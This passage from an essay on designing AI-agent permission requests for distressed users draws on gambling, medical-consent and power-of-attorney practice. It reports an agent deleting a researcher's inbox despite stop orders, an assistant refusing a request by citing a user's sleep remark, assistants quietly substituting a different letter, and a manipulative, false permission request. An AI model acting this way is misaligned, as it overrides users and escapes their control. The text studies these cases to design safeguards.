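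There is more evidence on shorter pauses in gambling. According to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 90-second break after an hour's play did not reduce gambling among 7,190 Norwegian players. British players received a 60-minute break after ten deposits in 24 hours, and the share who then stopped depositing for the day rose from 27% to 68%. But *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* found no effect on the next day or over the following weeks.

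Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) ran the strongest test of who benefits from mandatory breaks. In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, they randomly gave Norwegian players breaks of different lengths. A 15-minute break increased the time before hurried players gambled again by 1,863%, compared with 966% for less hurried players. The percentages are so large partly because hurried players had usually returned almost at once. Players who used a "logout" button on the break screen stayed away longest, though they may already have wanted to stop. Most of the effect disappeared when the experiment ended.

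This evidence may understate how much a wait could help when an assistant asks for permissions. A gambler faces the same temptation every evening, so a pause that works only for a day achieves little. Dana needs to get past only one bad night, provided the assistant doesn't ask again the next. But the evidence is also too hopeful, because a user may have a bill due before the wait ends, whereas an hour's pause in gambling doesn't put anyone's home at risk. A 24-hour wait may also be too short, since an eviction can frighten someone for weeks and dependence will be just as strong the next day.

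A waiting period is therefore acceptable only if urgent help doesn't have to wait. Dana should still be able to approve a single payment tonight, after seeing the amount and the recipient, while a request for standing authority waits until the next day. UK shoppers who buy goods online can instead cancel many purchases within 14 days. A right to cancel would be a poor substitute for a waiting period with an agent, because it might already have spent money that nobody would refund by the time she cancelled.

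### Make "stop" mean stop

Withdrawing consent has to take effect faster than giving it. The user needs one control that blocks new actions, cancels queued ones and lists anything already done that can't be reversed. Without it, telling users they can stop at any time makes the original request look safer than it is.

Typing "stop" in the chat may not be enough to halt an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued after being told to stop.

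Buttons can also fail to stop an agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five had a feature that paused for approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a user could reject something that had already happened. Related failures occurred when runs were cancelled or timed out. Live models triggered the approval failure in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural tasks, they usually took such actions one at a time, which hid the fault and makes it easy for developers to miss. Khan's fix is a single gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. It blocked all the measured failures and added about a thousandth of a second to each action.

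Revoking a permission may also leave the access in place. In *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, two permissions can cover the same data, and removing one has no effect while the other remains. A user who presses "stop reading my email" wants the agent to stop reading it, whichever permission allowed it.

Stopping the agent immediately can leave work half done, such as a cancelled direct debit with no replacement. The product should still stop the agent first, then show the user what is unfinished. If the agent kept its authority until everything was finished, it could delay its own removal.

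### Authority an agent cannot ask for

Under the gambling rule, a limit may also rise only at the *customer's* request, so the operator can't propose an increase and wait for the customer to agree. Some of an agent's authority should work the same way. The user could grant it on a settings page, but no agent could request it in conversation.

During a conversation, an agent knows the most about the user's troubles and has the most opportunity to apply pressure. Banning requests for broader authority there prevents a whole class of doubtful consent without anyone having to detect distress. It would be hard to justify letting an agent request open-ended spending, a bank password, the removal of payment confirmations, or the power to raise its own limits. Users should still be able to grant ordinary permissions, such as sending one letter, in the chat because they need them there.

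People seem to hold to a decision better when the agent can't reopen it. In the simulated-day study, participants set 16 "never" rules in advance, and these blocked 31 attempts to exceed the task. But participants approved most of the attempts they had not ruled out.

The ban has to be enforced technically, because an agent that operates a computer could open the settings page itself. Joshi requires saved permissions to be kept in a file that the model can't write to in any mode. The user should also have to confirm a permission change with a face or fingerprint check.

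If Dana asks, "Can you just pay my bills from now on?", the assistant should tell her that a setting exists and where to find it. It should not bring up the subject first or return to it later. This means some people will never discover a feature they would have liked. A settings page can also exclude a blind user who relies on the agent because menus are difficult, so the page has to work with a screen reader, and a human helpline should be able to guide people through it.

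### Is this paternalistic?

An adult who wants an agent to take over their bills tonight may reasonably resent having to take a quiz and wait 24 hours. This is a fair objection to those two measures, which restrict the user for the user's own good. It is a much weaker objection to neutral wording, a limit on repeated requests or a ban on asking, because these restrict the company rather than the user's freedom.

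The delay is easier to defend if it applies to everyone in the same position, as the banks' protective steps in *Etridge* do, because the assistant then doesn't have to guess who needs it. Such guesses can go badly wrong. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of assistants that used what they knew about people against their current wishes. In one, an assistant cited a user's earlier remark about poor sleep as a reason to refuse an unrelated technical request.

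Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people in which an assistant gave some of them a letter suspending an arrangement when the instruction was to cancel it. Of those, 75% sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched the instruction. A product that holds someone back should do so openly, so that they can object or go elsewhere.

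Some paternalism remains, because a calm, well-informed person will sometimes wait a day for nothing, and being treated like everyone else is little comfort if the delay costs them a late fee. The delay seems justified for authority that could empty an account, as long as single payments remain available, but it would not be justified for permission to read a calendar.

### Dana's request, rewritten

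In version (c), the assistant's original request might have read like this:

> I can take care of all this for you, Dana. To meet the 9 a.m. deadline, I need permission to send messages for you and pay up to £1,500 a month. You can change this later.
>
> **Always allow** | Not now

A better request would concern only the letter:

> **Send one email?**
>
> Your reply to your landlord is ready. You can send it yourself from Drafts, or the assistant can send it at 8 a.m.
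>
> The assistant would send this email once, to this address. You can edit or cancel it until 8 a.m. After that, it can't be recalled.
>
> If you'd rather send it yourself, the draft stays where it is and the assistant can keep helping you with it.
>
> **Send at 8 a.m.** | **I'll send it myself**

| Original | Rewritten | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Take care of all this" | Names one email | Promising relief plays on her fear and doesn't describe the permission |
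| "I need permission" to meet the deadline | She can send the reply herself | The claim was false, and it hid an option that needs no new authority |
| Messages in general | One email to one address | This is enough for the task, and the permission ends when the email goes |
| £1,500 a month | No mention of payments | The letter doesn't require any money |
| "You can change this later" | She can cancel until 8 a.m. | Changing a setting later wouldn't bring back a sent message |
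| Nothing about refusing | The draft and the help remain | Someone who depends on the assistant may fear losing it |
| "Always allow" or "Not now" | Two equal choices | Neither creates standing authority, and "Not now" implies that the assistant will ask again |

Sending at 8 a.m. also gives Dana a chance to reread the letter after some sleep and still meet the deadline.

If she wants help with payments, she can open the settings herself. The page might start with her electricity, water and phone companies, a total limit of £250 a month and an end date three months away, so the most she could lose would be £750. She would explain the permission in her own words, say whether anyone was urging her to grant it, and confirm it the next day. By then her brother may have gone home, which helps in version (c). In version (b) she will depend on the assistant just as much the next day, so waiting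 helps her less than knowing that she can leave the page without losing any help she already has.

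## What can be done when the user cannot validly consent now?

Even when a request is well designed, a user may be unable to give valid consent because she is too frightened to take in the terms or because the person beside her is really answering for her. Doctors and courts often face this problem, and they rarely do nothing. They may accept limited consent now and ask again later, follow instructions the person left earlier, bring in somebody else, or act without consent for a short time. Some of these methods suit AI agents much better than others.

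### A small yes now and a fuller one later

In the Swedish heart-attack trial, which compared two drugs that stop blood from clotting, the most urgent patients heard a short explanation and agreed aloud in front of a witness before doctors opened the blocked artery. They signed a consent form later, once they had time to read it, while the less urgent patients signed before treatment.

Of the patients Olsson and colleagues telephoned, 88% said they had not wanted more information at the time. Among the most urgent cases, 79% felt positive about having been asked, compared with 91% of the others. These figures may be too favourable because nurses working on the trial made the calls and did not interview the 6% of patients who had declined to take part.

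Some trials enrol patients first and ask for their consent afterwards, which researchers call *deferred consent*. In a British trial of the same two drugs, staff assigned patients a drug before discussing the research with them. The next day, only 4 of 1,829 patients refused to stay in the trial. By then a refusal could not change which drug they had been given, so the low number doesn't necessarily show that the others approved of how they were enrolled.

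People's views of deferred consent depend heavily on the risk. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* (Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd, 2022) reviewed 27 studies of what patients, the public and health workers think of it. In three low-risk studies, between 73% and 96% of people accepted it. In a trial of a procedure that removes clots from the brain after a stroke, 78% opposed deferred consent, though at most 33 people answered the survey. The review concludes that deferred consent is most acceptable when the research carries little risk, the treatment can't wait and the patient might benefit.

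An agent could borrow the Swedish method by asking for *provisional consent*, a limited agreement given in a crisis that lapses unless the person confirms it later. Dana might let her assistant send messages only to her landlord until noon. The assistant would then explain the permission again and ask whether she wanted it to continue, and the permission would end if she didn't answer. This could help her, the risk is modest if she reads each message first, and the reply may be urgent. The request for £1,500 a month is neither low-risk nor urgent.

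The permission must end if the user does not respond, because follow-up is unreliable. In *Emergency Consent*, only 53% of heart-attack patients and 61% of stroke respondents recalled having a conversation about the study after they joined it. The interviews took place two to three years later on average, so some people had probably forgotten. Still, a company that treated silence as agreement would keep permissions from users who had never reconsidered them.

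The British result suggests a second precaution, which is to ask for the permission as if it were new. If people seldom object to something that has already happened, almost everyone will say yes to "Shall I carry on?" A better question is "Would you give the assistant this permission today?"

Later confirmation means less when the agent has already done something that can't be undone. Suppose the assistant sends a letter at 2 a.m. admitting that Dana owes rent. If she objects at noon, the permission ends but the landlord still has the letter. If she approves, the company learns that she has no complaint, and the law of agency may hold her to the letter. But her approval doesn't show that the assistant was entitled to send it at 2 a.m., when there was no way to know what she would say.

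Provisional consent therefore suits steps that Dana can reverse later, such as booking an appointment she can cancel or scheduling a payment for the following afternoon. When a step is irreversible, her consent that night must be valid on its own, because refusing the next day would be too late. It may well be valid, since capacity depends on the decision, and Dana can probably decide about one letter that she has read.

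Researchers also have to decide what to do with the data of someone who later refuses consent. In one survey that Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite, 62% of people thought the researchers should still use what they had gathered before the refusal. Leaving people out can bias the results, which is a scientific reason to keep their data. A company has no comparable reason to keep data it read under a permission that the user later declined to confirm, so it should delete that data.

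### Instructions from a calmer day

Someone who expects a crisis can leave instructions for it. Some people with severe mental illness write *self-binding directives*, which tell clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. These are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas for release.

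*Why have I not been told about this?* surveyed 932 people with bipolar disorder and found that 88% wanted to plan their care in advance but 64% had not done so. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons 565 of them gave for their views on self-binding directives. Of these, 82% were in favour, and the great majority of supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. Another 12% were against, of whom two-fifths said that their thinking when unwell was still valid and half raised practical problems with writing or using a directive.

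Support may be lower among patients in general than in the survey, because fewer than 6% of those invited completed it and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Interest in self-binding was also associated with trust in mental health services, and a user who bound herself through a company's software would need similar trust in the company.

Many of these respondents had been through several episodes and knew how they behaved during them. Someone who panics about money every winter has similar knowledge, but a tenant who has just received her first eviction notice may not know how she will behave.

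Philosophers disagree about whether a choice someone made while calm should override what they want during a crisis. *Das kombinierte Modell der Entscheidungsassistenz* (Scholten, Gather and Vollmann, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient who suffered badly from the side effects of the antipsychotic haloperidol. He writes that he wants olanzapine instead in a future crisis. Later he becomes psychotic and is in danger of harming himself, but he refuses all medication because he believes it is poison.

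The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave one argument for following the directive. As *The problem of value change* explains, he distinguished people's critical interests, in how their lives go as a whole, from their experiential interests, in how they feel from day to day. A directive protects the critical interests. *New VSED Advance Directive*, which covers people who ask carers to stop feeding them in late dementia, adds that a person can't revoke a directive without understanding what they are revoking. The patient who thinks the drug is poison hasn't weighed his earlier reasons and rejected them.

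The argument against letting earlier statements decide is that people learn from experience and change their minds. *Consent in flux* discusses people who agree in advance to have a brain implant removed and then want to keep it. It argues that if they can still make the decision, their present preference should normally carry substantial weight, and an earlier statement should not automatically override it.

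These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns people who have lost capacity and the other concerns people who still have it. The difficult cases are those in which nobody can tell whether someone has capacity. Swiss law has a sensible rule for some of them. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors there must follow a directive unless it breaks the law or they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes.

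For an AI agent, much depends on whether the instruction narrows its authority or widens it. A narrowing instruction might read like this:

> Between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., don't accept any new permission from me. Save it and ask me in the morning. You can still draft anything I need.

Suppose Dana set this rule in March and, one night in June, tells the assistant to ignore it. The rule binds her far less than a psychiatric directive would, because she can still send her own letters and pay her own bills. The assistant should remind her that she made the rule and why. If she still wants to cancel it, the change can take effect at 8 a.m., so that she can't drop the rule during the hours she made it for.

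Dana might give a widening instruction such as, "If my rent is three days late and I haven't answered you, pay my landlord from this account, up to £900." This is valid advance consent to a clearly described payment, so the assistant doesn't need to ask for her consent in a crisis. But if Dana is there and says no, it should stop. Scholten and colleagues don't think even a clear directive is enough to justify treating a patient by force, which they would allow only if it is proportionate and independently reviewed. Paying late rent over Dana's objection would fall far short of that standard.

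Both examples depend on facts that software can check, such as the time, an amount or an unanswered message. A condition such as "when I'm too upset to decide" would depend on the assistant's reading of her mood. Psychiatry has the same problem with self-binding directives. According to Gergel and colleagues, the main worry is how to be sure that the person has lost capacity when the directive takes effect.

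Dana never wrote any instructions, so this method can't help her tonight. A company could invite users to write some during an ordinary week, as long as it didn't use the invitation to suggest broader permissions.

### Help from another person

Under English law, being a relative doesn't entitle someone to consent for an adult patient who can't decide. RCEM's *Consent Guidance* (2018), from the professional body for emergency doctors, says that only the patient, an attorney the patient has appointed, or someone with legal authority, such as a court-appointed deputy, can consent to an adult's treatment. By the same reasoning, Dana's brother can't tap "Allow" for her just because he is her brother, but he can still help her decide.

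Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. In *supported decision-making*, the helper explains, asks questions and talks through the options, but the person makes the decision.

Citing Article 12, the UN committee that monitors the convention rejects tests of decision-making capacity as discriminatory and wants states to forbid decisions on a disabled person's behalf, even in a crisis. Scholten and colleagues object that, in their example, this would defeat the patient's own plan. Germany's constitutional court has held that the committee's interpretation of the article carries considerable weight but does not bind the courts.

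Scholten and colleagues propose instead that clinicians presume the patient can decide, and offer support as soon as they see concrete signs of difficulty. Clinicians then assess capacity only if those signs persist. If the patient still can't decide, a representative with no conflict of interest, preferably someone who knows the patient well, works out what the patient would have chosen. Doctors make the decision themselves only when treatment can't wait for a representative or a court.

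Helping a patient decide can come first because it takes no choice away from her. This approach is also useful for software, which can give a frightened user a plain explanation without having to judge whether she is able to decide.

The supporter must also be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. Craigie notes that the UN committee's signs of undue influence are fear, aggression, threat, deception and manipulation. Dana's assistant has no obvious conflict when it explains the landlord's notice, but it does have one when it explains its own request for payment authority, so someone else should help her with that request. Craigie also observes that a friend asked to help with a loan decision would do a poor job if she only recited the terms and recorded the answer. A good supporter would ask Dana what the open-ended authority was for.

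### What a power of attorney requires

A *lasting power of attorney* is probably the closest human equivalent to what Dana's assistant is asking for. In England and Wales it lets a person, the donor, appoint an attorney to make decisions about either money and property or health and welfare. The appointment can outlast the donor's ability to supervise it, so the law imposes checks on it.

The Office of the Public Guardian's *Make and register your lasting power of attorney* says that an impartial person must witness the signatures and that the document has no effect until the office registers it. A *certificate provider* must also confirm that the donor understands the document and that nobody has coerced them into making it. The office's *Agreeing to act as a professional attorney* lists people who can't be certificate providers, including the attorney's business partners and employees.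 The donor can name people to notify before registration, and can object if the attorney applies to register the document. Registration takes 8 to 10 weeks, according to *Make, register or end a lasting power of attorney*.

Some of these checks could work on a smaller scale for AI agents, which might otherwise gain authority through a single tap at 1 a.m., although ten weeks would be too long to wait for an assistant to pay the gas bill. For open-ended control of an account, a company could require a short call with an independent adviser, who would do the certificate provider's job. It could also let the user name someone to be notified before the permission starts. The rule on business partners and employees would disqualify both the company's own staff and its second AI model from acting as the adviser.

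These checks can still miss a misunderstanding. Burges Salmon's *LPAs and the duties of a certificate provider* describes *TA v the Public Guardian*, in which a mother signed documents that made her daughter her only attorney. The new documents replaced an earlier one that had named all three of her children. After one of her sons challenged the new documents, investigators found that she thought all three children were still her attorneys.

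### Trusted contacts, and when not to trust them

FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, requires them to ask customers for a *trusted contact*, someone the firm can call if it suspects fraud or worries about the customer's health. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), the contact gets no power over the account. In a 2024 survey, 42% of investors said they had named one.

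FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a firm hold a transaction if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or who has an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days, and extensions can bring the total to 55. Within two business days of starting the hold, the firm must tell the customer's trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account, except anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The rule expressly covers exploitation through a power of attorney.

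FINRA (2026) has also asked the US securities regulator to approve delays for suspected fraud against customers of any age. In its January notice, FINRA proposed a limit of five business days.

ChatGPT has had a trusted contact feature since May 2026, but it addresses a different danger, self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can choose another adult, who must accept the role within a week. If the system detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the conversation, and if they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message without the chat transcript. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns users not to treat the feature as an emergency service.

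Few people may know about ChatGPT's crisis feature. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither the reporter nor the editor had been told about it, and neither was a colleague who opened a new account. When she asked the voice version about the feature, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature works only if users have set it up in advance. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, told NPR that people in her focus groups wanted to do this while they were thinking clearly.

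A similar feature could cover permissions. If Dana had chosen a friend in advance, the friend might receive a message saying that, starting the next day, the assistant would have standing authority to make payments, and suggesting that they call Dana. The message wouldn't mention the eviction. The friend could talk to Dana but couldn't approve or block the permission.

The trusted person may be the one applying the pressure. If Dana had named her brother, he would learn from the message in version (c) that his urging had nearly worked. FINRA's exception for suspects is right in principle, but a brokerage firm has staff who can investigate, while Dana's assistant has only what she types. The product could let her name two people, ask her each time which of them to tell, and let her remove one without alerting him. These measures would help little while her brother was watching the screen,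 so a contact's involvement should never count as proof that she agreed freely.

Some users have no trusted person who could act for them. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 15 people trained an AI agent to make decisions about resuscitation for them in imagined illnesses. Six of the 15 could not identify such a person. The agent's choices matched the participants' own 86.7% of the time, whereas earlier research found that human representatives misstate patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

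An isolated user like Dana in version (b) might welcome such an AI representative. But these participants had told the agent their preferences about a specific decision, and the comparison with human representatives comes from different studies. If an AI representative approved the assistant's request, one piece of software would also be granting authority to another. Some participants wanted a human to sign off on the agent's decisions, and a request for someone's money needs that safeguard at least as much.

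### Emergency treatment without consent

The GMC's *Decision making and consent* allows doctors to treat patients who haven't consented only under narrow conditions. A doctor must presume that a conscious patient has capacity and ask for their consent. If the patient is unconscious or lacks capacity, and the doctor can't find out their wishes, the doctor may give treatment that is immediately necessary to save their life or prevent a serious deterioration. If there is more than one option, the doctor must choose the one that least restricts the patient's rights and freedoms, including their future choices. Once the patient has recovered enough to understand, the doctor must explain what happened and discuss any further treatment.

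Under a broader rule in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anything done for a person who lacks capacity must be in their *best interests*. The Act doesn't define the phrase but requires a decision-maker to consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity. The decision-maker must also consider the person's past and present wishes, especially anything they wrote down while they had capacity, and help them take part in the decision as far as practicable.

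Parliament and the GMC wrote these rules for human decision-makers, so for an AI agent they are better used as an ethical guide than as a legal defence. They support brief, limited emergency help. Suppose a user with diabetes types that her blood sugar is dropping, then stops making sense and then stops replying. If her agent can already send messages, it could text her neighbour and ask him to knock on her door. It should tell him only what he needs to know, and tell her afterwards what it did.

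These rules don't justify giving the agent standing authority. Paying bills due next March isn't part of handling an emergency tonight, and open-ended access to an account restricts a person's future choices far more than a single message does. If the user will probably be able to decide tomorrow, it is normally in her best interests to leave the larger decision until then.

An agent's emergency power should also be narrower than a doctor's, covering only access the agent already has. If an agent could gain new access by declaring an emergency, a misunderstanding or a malicious email could give it access to someone's bank account. A user who wants more protection than this can write an advance instruction.

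Dana is awake and answering, so the exception doesn't apply to her. The best-interests test doesn't apply either, unless she lacks capacity. In version (c), the problem may be her brother's pressure rather than an inability to decide, and the remedy for that is to let her answer without him.

### When refusing does the harm

If a company is so cautious that its assistant does nothing for anyone whose consent is in doubt, it can harm those users, as delay and inaction can harm patients in medicine. Gergel and colleagues describe self-binding directives as a response to the harm people suffer when treatment comes too late. In Fitzpatrick and colleagues' review, research nurses tended to avoid enrolling patients when there was little time to assess them and seek consent, so those patients lost the chance of a new treatment.

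Caution can also be discriminatory. Craigie discusses the argument that withholding support from someone with a mental impairment imposes a disability on them. A user with memory problems may need an assistant to keep track of letters. Turning her away because of the problems that make her need help would leave her worse off than other users.

For each action, a company can compare the harm of wrongly refusing with the harm of wrongly going ahead. If the assistant refuses to help with a letter, Dana could miss a deadline and weaken her chance of keeping her home. Helping her write a brief, polite letter she didn't really need would do almost no harm. Wrongly accepting the payment authority is riskier than refusing it, because it exposes up to £18,000 in the first year. Refusing it would take a few hours of her time, or lead to a late fee at worst if she can still approve single payments.

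Companies will tend to notice when an assistant wrongly acts, but not when it wrongly refuses. A wrong payment leads to a complaint and perhaps a refund, but a letter the assistant refused to write leaves no trace in the logs. A user whose assistant refuses to help may also turn to a less careful one and type in her banking password, as many American bank customers have done. Companies should therefore record refusals as well as approvals, and check what happened to the people they turned away.

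### What Dana's assistant can do tonight

Dana's assistant can already read her email and draft replies. That is enough for nearly everything she needs before morning.

| What Dana needs | What the assistant can do now | What she does herself |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the notice | Pick out the dates and reasons, and explain them plainly | Checks the explanation with an adviser |
| To answer her landlord | Draft a short holding reply | Reads it and sends it |
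| To find evidence | List the emails about her tenancy, rent and repairs | Decides whom to show them to |
| To get advice | Draft a message to a housing adviser, with questions | Sends it, or rings when the office opens |
| To deal with bills | List the payments her emails say are due this week | Pays any urgent one through her bank |

The holding reply could be very short:

> I have received your notice and am getting advice about it. I will reply in full by Friday. Please contact me by email until then.

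This reply doesn't admit that she owes anything, agree to a moving date or promise money. It follows the GMC's principle of choosing the option that leaves the most choices open. If the landlord wants a fuller answer by 9 a.m., the assistant can draft one and mark any sentence that commits her to something.

If Dana asks the assistant to "just pay everything", it should say that it can't make payments, show her the list, point out anything due before noon, and tell her where the payment setting is.

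In version (a), the assistant might also suggest ringing a friend in the morning. In version (b), the message to the housing adviser matters most, because it brings in someone besides the assistant. In version (c), the draft will still be there after her brother has gone to bed, and she can change it before sending it.
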